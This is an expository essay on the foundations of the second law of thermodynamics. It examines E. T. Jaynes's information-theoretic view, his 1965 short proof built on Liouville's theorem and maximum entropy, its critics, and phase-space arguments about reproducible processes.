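# Whether the Second Law of Thermodynamics Is a Theorem about Inference

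## The second law, entropy, and missing information

According to the second law of thermodynamics, the entropy of an isolated system does not decrease. Physicists compute entropy from heat and temperature. The law covers many everyday processes that nobody sees happen in reverse, such as ice melting in a warm room, perfume spreading out of an open bottle, and a hot pan cooling on the counter. Hardly anyone doubts the law, but physicists and philosophers still disagree about why it holds.

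On one view, the second law describes how matter behaves and would hold even if nobody had ever thought about it. Ice melts because fast molecules in the air strike slow ones in the crystal and pass energy to them, and almost every way the motion can go ends with the energy spread out.

The American physicist E. T. Jaynes (1922–1998) gave the other answer. He took "entropy must rise" to be a statement about what a person can predict. Someone who knows the temperature, pressure and volume of a gas does not know where its molecules are. In Jaynes's view, entropy measures how much information that person lacks, and the second law follows from the rules for reasoning well with the information they have.

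Both answers must account for the fact that the equations governing molecules don't distinguish past from future. If every velocity in a gas were reversed, the molecules would retrace their paths. The direction of the law therefore can't be derived from those equations alone, and any proof must add something to them. The physicist Todd Duncan sorted the grounds people offer for the law into direct experience with heat, statistical treatments of mechanics, and information theory. In *Why Do We Believe in the Second Law?*, he also remarked that more than 130 years of attempted proofs had produced no single argument that was clearly satisfactory. He pointed out that the information-theory approach replaces the question of why heat flows as it does with the question of why missing information should increase with time.

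### Clausius's law

A litre of air contains roughly 2.5 × 10²² molecules. Its *microstate* is the exact position and momentum of every one of them. Each molecule has three position coordinates and three momentum coordinates, so the microstate of a gas of N molecules is a single point in a space of 6N dimensions, called *phase space*. The point traces out a curve as the molecules move. A *macrostate* is what an observer can learn about the gas from a chosen set of large-scale variables, such as energy, volume and pressure. An enormous number of microstates share one macrostate.

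Rudolf Clausius, the German physicist who gave the second law its classic form, stated it in 1854 in terms of heat alone, without any of these ideas. He wrote that heat cannot pass from a colder body to a hotter one unless something else changes at the same time, as quoted on the University of St Andrews' *Rudolf Clausius* page. A refrigerator moves heat from cold to warm, but its motor consumes work, which is the other change.

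Clausius then made the law quantitative. Suppose a body takes in heat reversibly, meaning so slowly that it stays in equilibrium throughout and always has the same temperature as whatever is heating it. Divide each small amount of heat dQ by the absolute temperature T at which it enters, and add up the results. The total depends only on the body's initial and final states, whatever route it took between them. So there is a function S of the body's state such that

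S(B) − S(A) = ∫ dQ/T, along any reversible path from A to B.

This is the *thermodynamic entropy*. Clausius coined the word "entropy" in 1865 in *Ueber verschiedene für die Anwendung bequeme Formen der Hauptgleichungen der mechanischen Wärmetheorie*, basing it on the Greek word for transformation and making it resemble "energy". He ended the paper by stating the second law for the whole universe: "The entropy of the universe tends toward a maximum."

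When one gram of ice melts at 273 kelvin, it absorbs about 334 joules, so its entropy rises by 334/273, or 1.22 joules per kelvin. The room, at 293 kelvin, loses this heat, so its entropy falls by 334/293, or 1.14 joules per kelvin. Total entropy therefore rises by 0.08 joules per kelvin. For the water to freeze again by returning the heat to the warmer room, total entropy would have to fall by the same amount.

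Thermodynamic entropy is defined only for equilibrium states, as Uffink (2006) points out in *Compendium of the foundations of classical statistical physics*. Clausius's result compares the equilibrium states before and after an adiabatic process (one in which no heat enters or leaves, though work may). It doesn't cover the entropy in between, so the popular claim that entropy climbs at every instant has no basis in classical thermodynamics. The law also doesn't guarantee that a disturbed gas will settle into equilibrium. That is a separate principle, which Uffink and Harvey Brown named the "minus first law", and Myrvold (2024) warns against conflating the two in *On the Relation of the Laws of Thermodynamics to Statistical Mechanics*. The distinction matters for judging proofs, because a proof of Clausius's law may assume that the gas settles.

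Because heat is the motion of molecules, the second law cannot be strictly true, a point Myrvold credits Maxwell with seeing first. No feasible way of preparing a gas excludes the rare microstates from which it would violate the law, so in statistical mechanics the behavior the law requires is very probable rather than certain.

### Three definitions of entropy

Two other entropies refer to microstates. The *Boltzmann entropy*, after the Austrian physicist Ludwig Boltzmann, belongs to a macrostate M:

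S_B(M) = k ln W(M)

W(M) is the volume of the region of phase space made up of all points with macrostate M, ln is the natural logarithm, and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, which gives the result the same units as Clausius's entropy. A microstate has the Boltzmann entropy of the macrostate it lies in. *Inferential vs. Dynamical Conceptions of Physics* (2013) emphasises that this definition does not involve probability.

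The *Gibbs entropy*, after the American physicist J. Willard Gibbs, belongs to a probability distribution. If ρ(x) is the probability density at the point x of phase space,

S_G = −k ∫ ρ(x) ln ρ(x) dx,

and for a list of separate states with probabilities pᵢ it is −k Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ. It is zero when one state on the list is certain, and k ln n when n states are equally likely. A single microstate has no Gibbs entropy; only a distribution over microstates does.

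In 1948 Claude Shannon arrived at the same sum while studying the capacity of communication channels. *Lectures on Probability, Entropy, and Statistical Physics* (Caticha, 2008) recounts how he wrote down a few conditions that any measure of the uncertainty in a probability distribution should satisfy, and found that only one formula satisfied them. The quantity is roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to find out which state is the true one. Sixteen equally likely states take four questions, and their Gibbs entropy is k ln 16, which is 4 k ln 2. So the Gibbs entropy is missing information, multiplied by a constant to give joules per kelvin.

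*Gibbs vs Boltzmann Entropies* (Jaynes, 1965) uses "Boltzmann entropy" for a different quantity from k ln W, one that Boltzmann computed from the distribution of a single molecule's position and momentum. Jaynes proved that this quantity equals the entropy of an ideal gas at the same temperature and density. It leaves out the forces between molecules, and the error grows in proportion to the size of the system. Jaynes accepted k ln W, which he derived from the Gibbs formula.

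### A gas in a box

The three definitions agree at equilibrium. A simple example is an ideal gas, whose molecules exert no forces on each other at a distance. Suppose N molecules at temperature T slowly push out a piston until their volume doubles, while a heat bath keeps T constant.

The gas does work NkT ln 2 on the piston. Its energy depends only on its temperature, so it must draw the same amount of heat from the bath. Dividing this heat by T gives a rise in thermodynamic entropy of Nk ln 2, or 5.76 joules per kelvin for a mole.

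The Boltzmann entropy is k ln W, where W is the volume of phase space open to the gas. This volume is the product of a position part and a momentum part. The momentum part stays the same because the energy does. Each molecule contributes a factor V to the position part, making it Vᴺ, so doubling V multiplies W by 2ᴺ and raises the entropy by k ln 2ᴺ = Nk ln 2.

If the probability is uniform over that region, with ρ = 1/W inside it and zero outside, the Gibbs entropy integral equals k ln W, the same as before.

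The agreement also holds for real gases, whose molecules exert forces on one another. Jaynes took the *canonical distribution*, in which the probability of a microstate of energy E is proportional to exp(−E/kT), and showed that changes in its Gibbs entropy match the measured ones for gases, liquids and solids. He also used a theorem of Shannon's to connect the Gibbs formula to k ln W in general. Let W be the volume of the smallest region of phase space that holds 99 percent of the probability. For a large system, k ln W per particle equals the Gibbs entropy per particle. The result is the same for the region that holds only 50 percent, because its volume is enormously smaller but the logarithm of the volume, per particle, is almost the same.

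### Liouville's theorem and the constant entropy

Now suppose the gas starts in the left half of a sealed, insulated box, with a vacuum on the right, and the partition is removed. The gas fills the box without absorbing heat or doing work, so its temperature is unchanged and it ends in the same state as after the slow expansion. Its thermodynamic entropy has therefore risen by Nk ln 2, and so has its Boltzmann entropy.

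Its Gibbs entropy has not changed at all. The reason is *Liouville's theorem*: the laws of mechanics carry any region of phase space into a region of equal volume. The proof takes a few lines. Write H for the energy as a function of the microstate. Each position coordinate q and its momentum p obey Hamilton's equations,

dq/dt = ∂H/∂p and dp/dt = −∂H/∂q.

The divergence of a flow determines how fast a small volume in it grows. For the flow in phase space, the divergence is the sum, over all the coordinates, of ∂²H/∂q∂p − ∂²H/∂p∂q. Every term is zero because the order of differentiation makes no difference, so a volume in phase space keeps its size as it moves, as it would in an incompressible fluid.

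Probability travels with the flow. A small cell of volume dx around the point x₀ starts with probability ρ₀(x₀) dx. Some time later the cell sits around another point, with the same probability inside it and, by Liouville's theorem, the same volume. So its density is the same too, and it contributes exactly as much to the integral of ρ ln ρ as it did at the start. Add up the cells:

S_G(t) = S_G(0).

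The argument does not require H to be constant over time, so the result also holds while someone moves a piston or varies a magnetic field, provided no heat flows.

The initial distribution filled the region of phase space in which every molecule is on the left. After the partition is removed, that region stretches and folds until it threads through the whole accessible region, which is 2ᴺ times larger, but its volume does not change. Gibbs compared this to stirring a coloured liquid into a clear one. The mixture looks uniform from a distance, but if nothing diffuses, each tiny drop is still either coloured or clear.

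Gibbs's remedy, still found in many textbooks, was *coarse-graining*, which divides phase space into small cells and replaces the density inside each cell with its average. This blurs the threads, and the entropy of the blurred distribution does rise. Jaynes objected that the rise comes entirely from the blurring. The blurred and unblurred distributions lead to the same predictions for pressure and every other large-scale quantity, so the difference between them cannot be what a laboratory measures. McGlynn (2025), in *Reminder of Jaynes’ views on two key issues of Gibbsian statistical mechanics*, adds that classical mechanics has no natural smallest cell, so whoever does the calculation must choose the cell size.

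Those who regard probabilities as objective features of the gas can instead abandon the Gibbs entropy and keep Boltzmann's, but they must then explain why microstates move into the larger regions. Jaynes kept the Gibbs entropy. According to *Predictive statistical mechanics and macroscopic time evolution* (2015), he regarded its constancy, usually one of the main obstacles to a theory of irreversible change, as the property that a proof of the second law needs. Either way, any proposed proof must reconcile a quantity that mechanics holds constant with a law about a quantity that rises.

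### Two views of probability

The Gibbs formula contains a probability, and it makes a difference what kind of thing that is.

Jacob Bernoulli and Laplace, who built the early theory of probability, took a probability to be a degree of certainty. Both were strict determinists who attributed uncertainty to human ignorance, not to chance in nature. Their one rule for assigning probabilities was the *principle of insufficient reason*: when there is no reason to favour one case over another, give them equal probabilities. Uffink attributes the decline of this view, from about 1830, to the theory's own success. Statisticians kept finding regularities in large numbers of events. The standard example is that deaths from horse kicks in the Prussian army follow the same pattern as raindrops on a tile. It became natural to think of a probability as a fact about the world, the *frequency* with which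 something happens in a long run of trials.

The frequency view fits dice and horse kicks but fits badly where there are no repeated trials, as in Caticha's examples of life on Mars and the chance that some far-off digit of π is a 7. No one can repeat the solar system, and the digit is fixed. Myrvold reports a near-consensus among philosophers that probability statements are not statements about frequencies, even though frequencies are often the best evidence for them. Many physicists still hold the frequency view.

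In statistical mechanics, the frequency reading takes the form of Gibbs's *ensemble*, an imaginary collection of many copies of the system under identical conditions. In *The foundations of statistical physics*, Pachter, Yang and Dill (2023) show how to derive the entropy formula from the ensemble by counting. If n₁ of N copies are in state 1, n₂ are in state 2, and so on, there are N!/(n₁! n₂! …) ways to arrange the copies. The logarithm of this number, divided by N, approaches −Σ f ln f as N grows without limit, where each f is the fraction of copies in a given state. So a frequentist and a Bayesian (someone for whom probabilities are degrees of belief) can use the same expression and get the same numbers.

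But a laboratory usually has one box of gas. To connect the imaginary copies to that box, physicists appealed to the *ergodic hypothesis* that a single gas, given enough time, passes through every microstate compatible with its energy, so that averages over time equal averages over copies. Rosenthal and Plancherel proved in 1913 that this hypothesis fails for realistic gases, and a weaker one replaced it. Jaynes did not need this connection, because for him the distribution describes what someone knows about the one box. The distribution is still not arbitrary. On the "objective" version of the Bayesian view, which Caticha traces partly to Jaynes, two people with the same information ought to assign the same probabilities.

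*Maximum Caliber* (2017) raises an obvious objection: if entropy is ignorance, whose ignorance is it, and why should it matter to something people can measure?

### The maximum entropy rule

Jaynes came across Shannon's work as a graduate student. According to Holmes's *Jaynes and the Principle of Maximum Entropy*, Jaynes thought it the most important work by any scientist since the Dirac equation. In 1957 he proposed to rebuild statistical mechanics on Shannon's work. Under his *maximum entropy principle*, or MaxEnt, one adopts the probability distribution with the greatest entropy among all those that fit what one knows. Any other choice would amount to claiming information one does not have. If one knows only the list of possible states, the rule gives them equal probabilities, as Laplace would have done.

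Suppose the one thing known about a system is its average energy U. The task is to maximise −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ over all probabilities that add up to 1 and satisfy Σ pᵢEᵢ = U, where Eᵢ is the energy of state i. Lagrange's method handles the two conditions by attaching a multiplier to each, here α and β, and setting a derivative to zero:

∂/∂pᵢ [ −Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ − α(Σ pⱼ − 1) − β(Σ pⱼEⱼ − U) ] = −ln pᵢ − 1 − α − βEᵢ = 0.

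Solve for pᵢ, and choose α so that the probabilities add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(−βEᵢ)/Z, with Z = Σ exp(−βEⱼ).

The value of U then fixes β. To check that the solution is a maximum, call it q and let p be any other distribution with the same average energy. Since ln x is at most x − 1, the sum Σ pᵢ ln(qᵢ/pᵢ) is at most Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ), which is zero. Rearranging shows that −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ is at most βU + ln Z, which is the value q attains.

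So far β is a bare number. It becomes a temperature through a comparison with Clausius. Let the energy levels shift slightly, as they do when a piston moves, and let U change as well. Differentiating k(βU + ln Z) gives

dS = kβ (dU − Σ qᵢ dEᵢ).

The sum on the right is the work that the shift of the levels does on the system. The rest of the energy change is heat, so dS = kβ dQ. This matches Clausius's dS = dQ/T if β = 1/kT. The distribution is then the canonical distribution, exp(−E/kT)/Z, and its entropy is the one that calorimeters measure.

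As an example of the rule, suppose an atom has two states, with energies 0 and ε, and an average energy of ε/4. The upper state must then have probability 1/4 and the lower 3/4. The ratio of the upper probability to the lower is exp(−ε/kT) = 1/3, so ε/kT = ln 3 ≈ 1.10. If ε is 0.025 electronvolts, the temperature is about 264 kelvin. With only two states, the average energy alone determines the probabilities, so MaxEnt isn't needed to find them.

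With two such atoms and a total average energy of ε/2, it does have work to do. There are now four joint states, and many distributions give the right average. Three of them are:

| Distribution | Both atoms low | Only the first high | Only the second high | Both high | Entropy (units of k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atoms always match | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.562 |
| Never both high | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 1.040 |
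| MaxEnt | 0.5625 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 | 0.0625 | 1.125 |

The MaxEnt row comes from treating the atoms as independent, each with probability 1/4 of being high, and its entropy is twice that of one atom. In the other two rows, the state of one atom carries information about the state of the other, and the given facts don't support such a link. If the atoms influence each other, the MaxEnt row will be wrong about them. Pachter and colleagues hold the person who set up the problem responsible for that error and for finding a better model.

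The recipe takes the list of states and their energies from physics, along with the choice of average energy as the quantity to hold fixed. *The Physics of Information* (2007) counts this clean separation of physical input from probabilistic argument among the method's merits. For a gas, the Gibbs integral involves a further choice, which is to measure uncertainty relative to volume in phase space. This amounts to treating equal volumes as equally likely before any evidence comes in. Whether a rational person is obliged to follow the rule at all is disputed.

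### Three claims under one name

The claim that the second law is a theorem of inference can mean at least three things, and a person may accept one and reject the others.

Clausius's own law is a claim about equilibrium states. If a gas in equilibrium is disturbed without heat entering or leaving, its thermodynamic entropy will be no lower once it has settled into equilibrium again. Jaynes published a very short proof of this in 1965 that relies largely on Liouville's theorem.

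In the same paper, Jaynes made a broader claim about reproducible processes. If an experimenter who controls only a few large-scale variables can make a system go from one macrostate to another every time, he argued, the second macrostate cannot have lower entropy than the first. He regarded the second law as a special case of this condition on any reproducible experiment.

The remaining claim is about random motion, such as the jitter of a pollen grain in water. Physicists describe it with the Langevin equation, which includes a random force, and the Fokker-Planck equation, which governs how the probability of finding the grain at each position changes over time. Some later authors set out to derive both equations by applying the maximum entropy rule to whole trajectories instead of momentary states, a method called *maximum caliber*, and then to show that entropy rises on average during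 the motion. Pachter and colleagues hold that maximum caliber plays the same role for systems out of equilibrium that MaxEnt plays for systems in equilibrium. If they are right, inference would yield a law about the whole course of a process, whereas Clausius's law compares only its start and end.

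## Jaynes's short proof of 1965, premise by premise

Clausius's law compares two equilibrium states, so a proof needs only the entropy at the start and at the end. In 1965 Jaynes used this to give a proof a few sentences long, which he called "almost unbelievably short".

Jaynes began with the thermodynamic entropy, which he called the *experimental entropy*, S_e. In equilibrium it equals the Gibbs entropy S_G of the canonical distribution whose average energy is the measured energy. Every other distribution with that average energy has a smaller S_G.

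1. At time 0 the system is in complete thermal equilibrium. The canonical distribution describes it, so S_e(0) = S_G(0).
2. Someone moves a piston or varies a magnetic field without letting heat in or out. The distribution evolves by the laws of mechanics, and by Liouville's theorem its Gibbs entropy stays the same: S_G(t) = S_G(0).
3. The system settles into equilibrium again, still without exchanging heat, and the evolved distribution correctly predicts its new energy.
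4. Among all distributions with that average energy, the canonical one has the greatest Gibbs entropy, which is the new experimental entropy. So S_G(t) ≤ S_e(t).
5. Therefore S_e(0) = S_G(0) = S_G(t) ≤ S_e(t). The measured entropy has not fallen.

Physicists had considered the constancy of the Gibbs entropy a flaw ever since Paul and Tatiana Ehrenfest published a severe critique of Gibbs's methods in 1912. Jaynes's proof uses this constancy to relate the initial state to the final one.

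The inequality in step 4 and Liouville's theorem are both mathematically proven, but an actual gas may not meet the conditions of the other steps.

### One mole of gas that doubles its volume

The example is again the insulated gas that expands from the left half of its box into a vacuum, this time with one mole at 300 kelvin. Once the gas has settled, we can compare two distributions. The first is the original distribution carried forward by mechanics, and its Gibbs entropy is unchanged. The second is the canonical distribution for the doubled volume, and its Gibbs entropy is higher by R ln 2, or 5.76 joules per kelvin, where R is Boltzmann's constant times the number of molecules in a mole.

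Myrvold finds that, in this case, the two distributions agree on almost everything a laboratory can check. They give the same probabilities for the energy, and nearly the same ones for how much gas lies in any sizeable part of the box. But the evolved distribution puts all its probability on microstates that the gas can reach from the left half. Under the canonical distribution, those microstates have a total probability of about (1/2)ᴺ, or one in 10 to the power 1.8 × 10²³.

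The extra 5.76 joules per kelvin enters when the physicist replaces the evolved distribution with the canonical one, a step that does not change the gas. Jaynes justified the replacement by arguing that entropy is supposed to measure all the ways the final macrostate could come about, including ways this experiment could never produce.

Myrvold adds an assumption about matter, which he calls the *Lethean postulate* after the river of forgetting in Greek myth. Under this postulate, a gas that has recently settled down in isolation responds to every measurement and every feasible manipulation exactly as if it had spent a long time in contact with a heat bath.

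The postulate changes the minimum work needed to put the gas back in the left half at 300 kelvin, using a heat bath at that temperature. Myrvold proves a statistical version of Clausius's law: the average heat the gas absorbs, divided by T, is at most its final Gibbs entropy minus its initial one. With the evolved distribution as the starting point, the difference is zero, so the gas might return without giving off any heat. With the canonical distribution, the difference is −5.76 joules per kelvin, so the gas must give off at least 1,729 joules on average, and someone must do at least that much work on it. Experimenters always have to do this work. A device that could reverse every molecule's velocity at once would avoid it, but nobody has one, which is a fact of physics rather than a rule of reasoning.

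The swap doesn't always add entropy. If the insulated gas instead pushes a piston out slowly until its volume doubles, it does work and cools, from 300 to 189 kelvin for a monatomic gas. The larger volume raises its entropy by 5.76 joules per kelvin, and the cooling lowers it by the same amount. For practical purposes, the evolved distribution is already canonical and step 5 holds as an equality.

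### The proofs Jaynes wanted to replace

The best-known earlier argument was Boltzmann's *H-theorem* of 1872. He defined H as the number of molecules times the average of ln w, where w is the probability density for one molecule's position and momentum. He showed that if molecules about to collide have unrelated velocities, collisions in a dilute gas make H fall until the velocities follow the bell-shaped Maxwell distribution. So −kH rises, and many textbooks presented this as the second law.

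Jaynes accepted that the theorem shows a gas tending towards the Maxwell distribution, but he denied that this is the second law, which concerns the direction in which pressure, volume and temperature change. In his view, a proof of the second law must show that some quantity increases and that it is the quantity calorimeters measure. The quantity −kH meets the second condition only in a gas without forces between its molecules.

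The discrepancy can be large, as in a simple crystal. Half of the heat the crystal absorbs goes into the motion of its atoms and half into stretching the bonds between them. Warming a mole of it from 300 to 330 kelvin at constant volume raises its entropy by 3R ln 1.1, or 2.38 joules per kelvin. But −kH includes only the motion, so it rises by 1.19 joules per kelvin. Jaynes also proved that −kH is never smaller than the Gibbs entropy, because computing H discards any information about how the molecules are related. The two are equal only when the molecules are statistically independent.

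His complaint about coarse-graining was of the same kind, but coarse-graining also depends on the dynamics. For the blurred entropy to reach its equilibrium value, the motion must spread the distribution evenly over all the cells, a property called *mixing*. Frigg (2008) points out in *A Field Guide to Recent Work on the Foundations of Statistical Mechanics* that mixing is defined only in the limit of infinite time and that many realistic systems lack it. Jaynes avoided the problem by assuming that the system reaches equilibrium.

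Myrvold defends coarse-graining and rejects as false the common complaint that nothing motivates it. His reason for it is the 1,729 joules, because the smoother distribution gives the stricter limit on heat, which is the useful one. He also notes that the canonical distribution for the doubled gas is itself a smoothed version of the evolved one. Jaynes was therefore closer to the coarse-grainers than he suggested. He too replaced the evolved distribution with a smoother one, but he used the measured quantities to determine how much detail to drop.

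### What "complete thermal equilibrium" excludes

Step 1 includes the word "complete" because of an experiment that Erwin Hahn reported in 1950. Many atomic nuclei have a *spin*, which makes them behave like tiny magnets. Hahn lined up the spins in a magnetic field and tipped them sideways with a radio pulse. They turned around the field direction in step and gave off a signal. Because the field was slightly uneven, some spins turned faster than others, so they drifted out of step and the signal died away. A second pulse put the fast spins behind the slow ones. When the fast spins caught up, the signal came back as an echo.

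An idealised mole of spins starts out perfectly aligned, with zero entropy. Once the signal has decayed, there is no net magnetisation. Given only that fact, the maximum entropy rule makes both states of each spin equally likely, so the total entropy is R ln 2, again 5.76 joules per kelvin. When the echo arrives, the entropy is back to zero. Jaynes called spin echoes a "gross violation" of any statement of the second law that leaves out the system's past.

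The trouble appears in step 1 of the proof. If the preparation has confined the microstate more tightly than the canonical distribution allows for, S_G(0) is less than S_e(0). The remaining steps then show only that the final entropy is at least S_G(0), so the final entropy may be lower than the entropy measured at the start. Jaynes therefore restricted the law to processes that begin in complete thermal equilibrium. The only test he could offer for this was that the system be "aged", with its measured quantities constant for long enough, and he conceded that experimenters can learn only from experience how long that is. The spins show no signal between the two pulses, so they would pass this test if the required time were set too short.

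Some physicists reject step 1 for a different reason. *Gibbs and Boltzmann Entropy in Classical and Quantum Mechanics* (2019) argues that the Boltzmann entropy, not the Gibbs entropy, corresponds to thermodynamic entropy, especially in the second law. The dispute is about whether entropy is a property of an individual gas or of a probability distribution. It does not affect the arithmetic of the proof, because the two entropies change by the same amount for a mole of gas in equilibrium.

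### Whether the system settles, and at what energy

Jaynes assumed that the system would "come once more" to equilibrium, by which he meant that quantities such as pressure would stop changing. He didn't explain why they would. A proof of Clausius's law doesn't need that explanation, but without it the proof can't explain why perfume spreads through a room.

The assumption can fail in a way that a glance at the pressure gauge might not reveal. Suppose a mole of molecules that never collide with one another is held at 300 kelvin in an insulated rectangular box with perfectly smooth walls. Motion along the length of the box never turns into motion along its width or height. If one end wall is pushed in slowly until the box is half as long, each molecule's speed along the length doubles. This quadruples the energy of that motion and doubles the total energy of the gas. A physicist who knows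 only the energy and the volume will assign the canonical distribution for 600 kelvin and conclude that the entropy has risen by 2.88 joules per kelvin. But pulling the wall slowly back restores the original speeds, and the physicist must then conclude that the entropy of an insulated gas has fallen by the same amount. This happens because the compressed gas was never in the equilibrium that the physicist assigned to it.

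This example illustrates an objection by the philosopher Lawrence Sklar, which Frigg relates. Jaynes often said that his method did not depend on how thoroughly a system explores its phase space. Sklar replied that if the motion conserves some quantity that nobody has noticed, the maximum entropy rule will give wrong predictions. The physicist can correct them by finding the quantity, which in the box is the energy of motion along each direction, and adding it to the known facts. But one has to study the dynamics to know that such a quantity exists.

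The second half of step 3, that the evolved distribution gives the right energy, is also an empirical assumption, and Jaynes introduced it with an "if". In a free expansion it holds automatically, because energy is conserved. When someone drives a piston, the final energy of the gas depends on its microstate, and the distribution gives only an average. Frigg compares this with a die, whose throws average 3.5 although none shows 3.5. To expect one measurement to match the average, one must also assume that the measured quantity has nearly the same value for almost all likely microstates.

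This is a safe assumption for ordinary pistons and moles of gas, but it fails if the apparatus magnifies small differences. Suppose a weight balanced on an edge is equally likely to fall to one side and stir the gas, adding 100 joules, or to fall to the other and add nothing. The average is 50 joules, which no run of the experiment produces. Jaynes's companion argument in the same paper, based on volumes in phase space, excludes such cases by covering only processes that turn out the same way every time.

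Seifert (2019), in *Entropy and the second law for driven, or quenched, thermally isolated systems*, instead derives a second law for driven systems from theorems about the work done on them and an assumption about how fluctuations in that work grow with system size. He shows that the entropy of a large system cannot fall by an amount proportional to its size. Like Jaynes, he needs a premise about fluctuations in large systems, but he states it explicitly, whereas Jaynes leaves it implicit in the "if".

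### The critics and Parker's verdict

Step 5 compares the start with one later time. Sklar restated the proof for the general case, in which a physicist measures several quantities at a later time t₁ and takes the distribution of greatest entropy that fits their predicted values. Calculated this way, the entropy can't be lower at t₁, or at a still later time t₂, than at the start, but it can be lower at t₂ than at t₁. Lavis and Milligan noted this in their 1985 review of Jaynes's collected papers, and Sklar noted it after them. The entropy of the spins, for example, rises from zero to 5.76 joules per kelvin and then returns to zero.

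One remedy is to start again each time from the new distribution, carrying it forward from t₁ instead of the original one. The entropy then never falls from one calculation to the next. Lavis and Milligan replied that the entropy at a given moment would depend on when earlier predictions had been made, which Frigg finds odd even on a radically subjective view of probability. The remedy also raises the question of whether the physicist may discard the information in the old distribution.

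Parker (2011), in *On an Unbelievably Short Proof of the Second Law*, reviews the published criticisms and concludes that they are misplaced. In the journal version, *On Jaynes's Unbelievably Short Proof of the Second Law* (2022), he cites Lavis and Milligan, Sklar, and "The Problem of Irreversibility", a 1986 paper by the philosopher John Earman. He thinks some critics have expectations that don't fit an information-based approach. Others, in his view, want results that would require assumptions Jaynes never made, though Jaynes sought only a weaker conclusion.

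This defence of the five steps is right, because Jaynes set out to compare a starting equilibrium with a final one, and he did. But experimenters run one process after another, and to apply the law again to the doubled gas they must begin from the new canonical distribution. If they keep the old one, they get only the weak limit, under which the gas might go back into the left half without any work being done on it. So the critics are asking for something that users of the second law need, though Jaynes's proof was not meant to supply it.

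Parker thinks the real weakness is step 2, which Caticha, who presents the proof in his lectures, considers the least controversial. Jaynes assumed that the system evolves exactly by the laws of mechanics, and Parker finds this assumption too strong for someone with Jaynes's view of probability. A person who knows only the pressure and volume of a gas is unlikely to know every force that acts on it. If she can't tell which of several slightly different stray fields was present, her distribution is an average of the distributions those fields would produce. Each of these has the original Gibbs entropy, but an average of different distributions with the same entropy always has a higher entropy.

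For her, then, the Gibbs entropy rises. The conclusion still stands, because step 5 holds as long as S_G(t) has not fallen. But the rise undercuts Jaynes's remark that the constancy of the Gibbs entropy is "precisely the dynamical property we need". Some of the 5.76 joules per kelvin now comes from her ignorance of the forces, before the swap, so the swap contributes less.

Real systems are never perfectly isolated, since nothing shields them from gravity. Frigg describes a view he calls interventionism, which holds that these outside disturbances drive systems to equilibrium. Its critics answer that the gas and its surroundings together form a larger system, to which Liouville's theorem applies again.

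### The proof in the classroom

McGlynn uses the surroundings to give students a physical reason for the swap. After the free expansion, he puts the gas in contact with a large heat reservoir at the same temperature. No net heat flows, so the thermodynamic entropy of the gas doesn't change. By Liouville's theorem, the Gibbs entropy of the gas and reservoir together doesn't change either. But the contact correlates them, and the separate Gibbs entropies of two correlated systems always add up to more than their joint entropy. The reservoir is so large that its entropy hardly changes, so the Gibbs entropy of the gas must rise.

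This inequality shows only that there is some rise. McGlynn argues that the distribution of the gas must eventually become canonical, and if the contact lasts until then, the rise is the full 5.76 joules per kelvin. The thermodynamic entropy didn't change during the contact, so it must have had the canonical value before the gas touched the reservoir. Jaynes had justified the canonical distribution mainly by what an observer doesn't know, whereas McGlynn justifies it by how entropy is measured, through reversible exchanges of heat with bodies of known temperature.

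McGlynn wrote his article because he thinks teachers have largely forgotten Jaynes's treatment. Some researchers still see the constant Gibbs entropy as a defect. *The Entropies* (2026) says this constancy "contradicts the Second Law of thermodynamics" and suggests that Shannon's formula may not apply to a system of fixed energy. It then cites Jaynes's 1965 paper, but only as evidence that Boltzmann's entropy grows.

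## Why a process that works every time cannot lower entropy

Jaynes worried that his proof was too short to show the physical reason for the law. So the 1965 paper adds a second argument, which uses only volumes in phase space and needs no probability distribution.

Suppose an experimenter prepares a gas by setting its pressure, volume and temperature. This puts the gas in a macrostate A, which occupies a region of phase space with volume W(A). She can't choose which microstate in that region the gas is in, and it will differ each time. She then changes the gas without letting heat in or out, for example by pulling out a partition. For the gas to end in macrostate B every time, the procedure must work from every microstate in A.

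Mechanics carries region A to a new region, which by Liouville's theorem has the same volume. Success from every starting point means that the whole of this new region lies inside B. A region cannot fit inside a smaller one, so

W(A) ≤ W(B), and therefore k ln W(A) ≤ k ln W(B).

Jaynes, in *Clearing Up Mysteries* (1989), compared this with pumping water between tanks. All the water in one tank will fit into a larger tank but not into a smaller one. Someone who doesn't know where a particular molecule is in the first tank can still be sure of moving it to the larger tank. With the smaller tank, the chance of success is roughly the smaller tank's volume divided by the first tank's.

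The argument holds even if A or B is not an equilibrium state. A metal bar with heat flowing steadily through it has a macrostate with a volume W, although Clausius's definition does not assign it an entropy. That is why Jaynes called the second law only a special case of the argument's conclusion.

The volumes must cover every system that takes part in the process. A freezer turns water into ice every time and lowers the water's entropy, but the relevant region is that of the water, the motor and the kitchen together. Jaynes pointed out that including too much does no harm, because a system that takes no part adds the same entropy before and after.

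The experimenter also has to do the same thing on every run. Leo Szilard imagined a box holding a single molecule, with a partition slid into the middle. Someone who finds out which half the molecule is in can let it push the partition towards the empty half, and so gain work from a single source of heat. *Maxwell demons in phase space* (2015) treats such feedback as a way around Liouville's theorem, because it contracts a region of phase space. The theorem still holds for the box and the measuring device together, because the device ends up in one of two states depending on where the molecule was.

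### How much entropy luck can remove

A procedure may also lower entropy now and then by chance, and the same reasoning limits how often. Let W(B) be smaller than W(A). The microstates in A that lead to B fill some part of A. Mechanics carries that part into B without changing its volume, so the volume of the part is at most W(B). If all the microstates in A are equally likely, the chance of starting in the right part is

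P ≤ W(B)/W(A) = exp(−drop/k), where drop = S(A) − S(B).

Equal likelihood is a new assumption, which the argument about processes that always work did not need.

Dewar and Maritan (2011), in *The second law, maximum entropy production and Liouville's theorem*, found a case that reaches this limit. Suppose A leads to B every time, as when a gas spreads from half a box into the whole of it. If every velocity is then reversed, the microstates that came from A retrace their paths, and no others in B get back to A. Someone who can prepare B with reversed velocities, but has no finer control, therefore gets back to A with probability exactly W(A)/W(B). Dewar and Maritan also derived a form of the *fluctuation theorem*, in which a path that lowers entropy by s is exp(−s/k) times as likely as the reversed path, which raises it by s.

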